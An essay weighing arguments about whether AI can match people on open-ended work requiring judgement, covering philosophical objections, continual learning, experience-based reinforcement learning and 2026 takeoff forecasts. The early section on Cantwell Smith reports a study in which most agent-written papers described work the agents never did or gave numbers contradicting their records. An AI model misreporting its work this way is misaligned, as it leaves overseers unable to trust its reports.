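The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith attributes the limit to how AI systems are designed. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he uses *reckoning* to mean manipulating the representations a system receives as input, which symbolic programs and neural networks both do. *Judgement*, as he uses the word, also requires a system to defer to the world rather than to its own representations, and to care whether it is right.

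Brian Cantwell Smith gives the example of a cup of coffee that seems to jump two inches into the air. He would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk, because he knows that cups don't jump. He might even have to change the categories he uses to describe the scene. He concludes that deep learning will not match human intelligence even with faster processors, more data and better algorithms. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* describes his target as current and proposed forms of AI, which leaves room for some other kind of machine.

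GPT-6 Astra's mistake at Epoch AI resembles the coffee example, since it reported missing answers as a discovery instead of as a possible fault in its own setup. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) provides broader evidence. Scientists at US national laboratories each contributed an unpublished idea for following up their own work, along with conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nine leading agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

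These failures fit Cantwell Smith's description, but they don't show that the design causes them. His argument assumes, without proof, that only a system with something at stake can reliably defer to the facts. The failures could also come from training, since agents rewarded for papers that look finished will learn to produce them. Developers could train agents to report their work more honestly, because it is fairly easy to check a paper against the experiment's records. It is harder to reward agents for noticing that an experiment rests on a bad assumption, and for that failure his argument remains a reasonable hypothesis.

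### Modelling a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Their two premises, according to University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*, are that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system (the brain and nervous system) and that mathematics cannot model such systems well enough to run them on a computer. Smith said that overcoming this would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus, according to University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022).

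Prediction can fail even in a very simple system. Repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) gives 0.55 after 12 steps if x starts at 0.3, but 0.15 if it starts at 0.3001. A tiny error in measuring the starting point soon makes a forecast useless, and a brain is far more complicated than this system.

But a program can still imitate how this system typically behaves. For example, from almost any starting point, the numbers are above one half about 50% of the time in the long run. Likewise, predicting one brain is a different task from doing what brains can do. Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion depends on the further premise that a machine can match a brain's abilities only by modelling the brain. The systems that solved the Winograd schemas and proved the Unique Games Conjecture did not model a brain.

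Landgrebe could answer that living systems have no fixed long-run pattern to imitate, because their history keeps changing them. That is a good reason to think a machine must keep learning, but so must people in a new job. He also holds that language models absorb surface regularities without grasping meaning in open contexts, according to *Show Notes for Episode 3* of a podcast that interviewed him. If a model could do the work without grasping the meaning, this claim would be about understanding and would not imply a limit on performance. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect a permanent gap.

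### Examples that fit more than one rule

Another structural argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. In 1982 Saul Kripke illustrated it with someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person says 125. But suppose they had always used "plus" to mean an operation that gives the usual sum for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All their earlier answers fit that rule too, so those answers cannot show that 125 rather than 5 is correct.

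The same holds for any training set. If 20 new cases each need a yes or a no, there are 2²⁰ (just over a million) ways to answer them, all consistent with every earlier example. A critic of AI can conclude that no amount of data will teach a machine the rule people have in mind.

The premise is true, but it applies equally to people, who were Kripke's subject. Children also learn addition from finitely many examples. On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, 125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57 because a community agrees in practice and corrects anyone who answers differently. A learner needs only a tendency to continue as the community does, not examples that rule out every alternative. Language models evidently apply "plus" to new sums in the usual way.

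People may still have an advantage with a new norm, because those who follow it have similar bodies and upbringings and correct one another daily. A model's tendencies come from its design and training, and the experiments on shortcuts showed that these can lead it to learn a rule nobody intended. Only experiments can show how often this happens. The philosophical argument gives no reason to think that machines face a barrier people don't.

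### Learning on the job

A new employee usually does better work after six months than in the first week. A language model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while people use it, so some critics conclude that it cannot learn a job the way a person does.

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) connects this problem to Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's Big World Hypothesis, under which the world is orders of magnitude larger than any agent in it. The world will therefore always seem to the agent to be changing. If that is right, no training set can be complete, and an agent has to keep learning. *Continual learning* is the field that studies how to do this.

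Fixed weights do not necessarily prevent an agent from learning. It can keep notes on what a client disliked and read them before the next job, which will change its behaviour. How much it can learn this way is a harder question. Suppose an agent reads and writes 100,000 tokens each working day and can consider a million at once. It runs out of room after ten days. A year of 250 working days produces 25 million tokens, so notes covering the year must be at least 25 times shorter than the full record to fit. Either a person or the agent must decide which details will matter later, and rule-based programs failed because they also required judging relevance in advance.

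Developers could instead keep adjusting the weights during use. But new training can overwrite old skills, and a single office supplies few examples, often with slow feedback. Continual learning was still an open research problem in 2026, addressed by papers including *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) and *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026). Companies release updated models every few months, but those don't cover a particular office's habits.

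This is the most concrete version of the design claim, since it names a feature and explains how that feature could cause failures. It is also the easiest for developers to make obsolete, because they can add better memory or further training without giving up language models.

### Tasks that once seemed impossible

People who think the gap is temporary often point to earlier predictions of failure. Bar-Hillel thought no program could work out which kind of pen held the box, and AI systems solved the Winograd schemas within a decade. This record is a good reason to doubt that AI will never close the gap, but it is less helpful for predicting when it might, because optimists have been wrong too. Elon Musk said in 2020 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. In 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

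Progress on less tidy work provides better evidence. The agents METR tested improved as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones, and the best Remote Labor Index score rose to 15.8% by July 2026. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks.

Whether the gap is growing depends partly on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. Going from 2.5% to 15.8% multiplies the odds of success by about 7.3. If the odds improved by the same factor on a test where models began at 50%, they would reach 88%, and the gap between the two tests would widen from 47.5 to 72.2 percentage points. The gap in points can therefore widen even when the odds improve equally on both kinds of task, if one starts much lower.

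Kapoor and colleagues also have more direct evidence from their CRUX project, in which expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. The rejections show poor performance but not slow improvement, and the researchers claim only that agents cannot do this work yet. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

Models can also improve at one part of an open-ended task before another. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but they mostly failed to choose better questions. The comparison is narrow because it uses only one scholar's work. Still, success in study design is hard to specify, so the result counts against the view that progress stops wherever a verifier is missing.

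### Learning from consequences

David Silver, who led the work on the game-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, combine two of the claims in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They make the design claim about systems that only imitate people, which they think likely cannot become superhuman in many important areas. They say "not yet" about AI in general, because they think today's technology is a sufficient basis if developers choose the right algorithms. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea.

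Their argument starts with the limits of human ratings. If an expert judges cake recipes only by reading them, an AI system trained on those judgments cannot learn to find recipes that are better than the expert realises. It can learn to find them if the reward comes from people who eat the cake. Their term for this is a *grounded reward*, because it measures what an action led to. They want agents to learn from such rewards over months or years, and to plan by predicting the consequences of their actions.

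Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning did not progress from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. They propose a reward that changes in response to the user. For example, a user might ask a health assistant to improve their fitness. A neural network combines signals such as steps, sleep and resting heart rate into a score, and the assistant learns to raise it. If the user reports being exhausted after a week of long walks, the network gives steps less weight and sleep more. Nobody has to specify the goal completely at the start, because the user's feedback keeps correcting the reward.

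This is a serious answer to the problem of unwritten terms, but it works only for faults that the user notices. Mollick had to tell Fable 5.2 that its literature course was joyless, and a user who hadn't noticed could not have corrected it. Slow feedback is another obstacle. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding a science agent according to measured carbon dioxide levels, but those levels take years to respond and are affected by many other factors.

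Their main success also comes from a controlled domain. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics system, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more, which was possible because a proof checker could judge them. The approach looks promising for work whose results arrive soon and reflect what people want, but it has not yet been shown to handle other work.

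### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", expects the gap to close very soon. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Once it arrives, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

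The forecasters' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which matches the forecasters' figure for the speedup due to AI. The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

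| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup per point on Epoch's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | 2027 |
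| Keep only the runs of the project's own model that match a speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent because several use the same data from Anthropic. In August, even the forecasters' most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November, and they could not firmly say why it was wrong. Earlier, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. They have been too optimistic about some things and too cautious about others, so the precise dates are less reliable than the direction of the change.

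Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. Going from AI research to virtually all tasks may depend on data that companies can collect only in other fields. People with longer forecasts dispute this step, and METR's report doesn't address it.

Tadepalli also doubts the size of the speedup. Anthropic staff reported in informal polls that AI made their work as much as 12 times faster, and calculations that attribute most of the acceleration to AI have used a factor of 7. Tadepalli's figures fit a rule in which making everyone s times faster is worth as much as having s² times as many people. At a factor of 7, Anthropic should therefore be willing to lose 98% of its researchers rather than give up AI. The median OpenAI researcher would give up only 40% of headcount to keep AI, which implies a factor of about 1.3. Staff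 at the two companies answered different questions, but the discrepancy is too large to ignore. Tadepalli thinks that extra computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, directly tested one ability that the forecasts require. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, and companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Even so, the result fits poorly with forecasts that a superhuman researcher will arrive within months.

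ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, calculates what happens if judgement improves more slowly than other skills. The model has two kinds of research taste. One is choosing small experiments whose gains survive at full scale, which a company can soon check. The other is knowing whether a gain on a measure is worth anything in real use, which is much harder to check. If both improve at 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027. If the second kind improves at only 0.5, the date moves to February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption, not a measurement. But the calculation shows that a large weakness in judgement need not be a permanent barrier, and in this model it causes a delay of only 20 months.

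### When people have no standard either

Some of the apparent limit may come from the task itself. No single answer can satisfy readers who disagree about whether a post is insulting, and METR's maintainers rejected some human fixes as well as AI ones. An AI system could therefore fall short of a perfect score on such work without doing worse than a person.

This position is correct but incomplete. It shows that not every low score is a failure of machines, but it can't explain why AI does worse than people at the same task. For example, those maintainers accepted human fixes more often than AI code that had passed the tests. The position explains most where people disagree among themselves, as in moderation, and least where a client or maintainer can easily tell good work from bad.

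### A gap that moves

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify. In September, he wrote that people would keep the "interstitial" tasks between the specified ones, which are essential but hard to formalise. In his view, AI will take over more tasks as it improves, but some work will always remain for people.

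These remaining tasks can limit how much AI speeds up a whole project. If AI finishes 80% of the work instantly and people do the other 20% at their old speed, the project goes only five times faster. Experience in software development gives some support to Narayanan's view. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are much better off.

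Epoch's basic chart and the maintainers' rubrics in FrontierCode both show work crossing the boundary between what can and cannot be specified. But if people call a task specifiable only after AI has learned to do it, no result could count against the claim that AI does worse where success cannot be fully specified. The Unique Games proof is hard to classify because the statement to prove was fully specified, but nobody could have specified the proof's central idea. To turn the claim into a real prediction, someone has to list the interstitial tasks now, such as choosing research questions, noticing impossible requests and deciding when to abandon a project.

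### Reliability and slow adoption

A system can be able to do a task long before anyone trusts it to do the task alone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, the ability to predict failure, and the severity of failures. It finds that greater capability does not automatically improve these. Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time. One always fails at the same tenth of its tasks, so a manager can give those tasks to a person. The other fails at random, so somebody has to check everything it does.

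Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the wider argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades, as with electricity, because organisations and laws change slowly.

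This is mainly a claim about the use of AI, and it would hold even if models learned to do open-ended tasks well. It therefore conflicts less with rapid progress in laboratories than with forecasts that such progress will soon transform everything else. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) writes that he thinks the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself, which the AI Futures Project expects.

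### Results that would count against each position

What researchers should see by the end of 2028 depends partly on which of these positions is right. None of the results below would settle the dispute alone, but each would be hard for supporters of the relevant position to explain.

| Position | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Cantwell Smith: reckoning cannot become judgement | Language models find hidden faults in experiments as often as experienced researchers do, without a prompt to look for them |
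| Landgrebe and Smith: human-level AI is impossible | An AI system does an ordinary office job for a year, through changes nobody planned for, and blind reviewers rate its work as highly as its colleagues' |
| Finite examples keep machines, but not people, from learning a rule | After a dozen examples of a group's new rule, models judge unforeseen cases as the group does, as often as human newcomers |
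| Models with fixed weights cannot learn a job | An agent that only keeps notes improves as much in six months as a new employee |
| Progress carries over to open-ended work | Scores on checkable tests keep rising while clients and maintainers accept no more AI work than before |
| Silver and Sutton: experience will close the gap | Agents that learn from real consequences do no better at open-ended work than agents that learn from human ratings with equal computing power |
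| Lifland and colleagues: a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Leading companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2028, and no deliberate slowdown explains it |
| The limit lies in the task | Blind graders clearly prefer skilled people's work even on tasks where they disagree about the standard |
| Narayanan: the gap moves but remains | AI chooses projects, deals with clients and decides when to stop, as well as people do, although nobody has specified how |
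| Narayanan and Kapoor: adoption will be slow | Whole industries reorganise around a new AI ability within a year or two and produce far more as a result |
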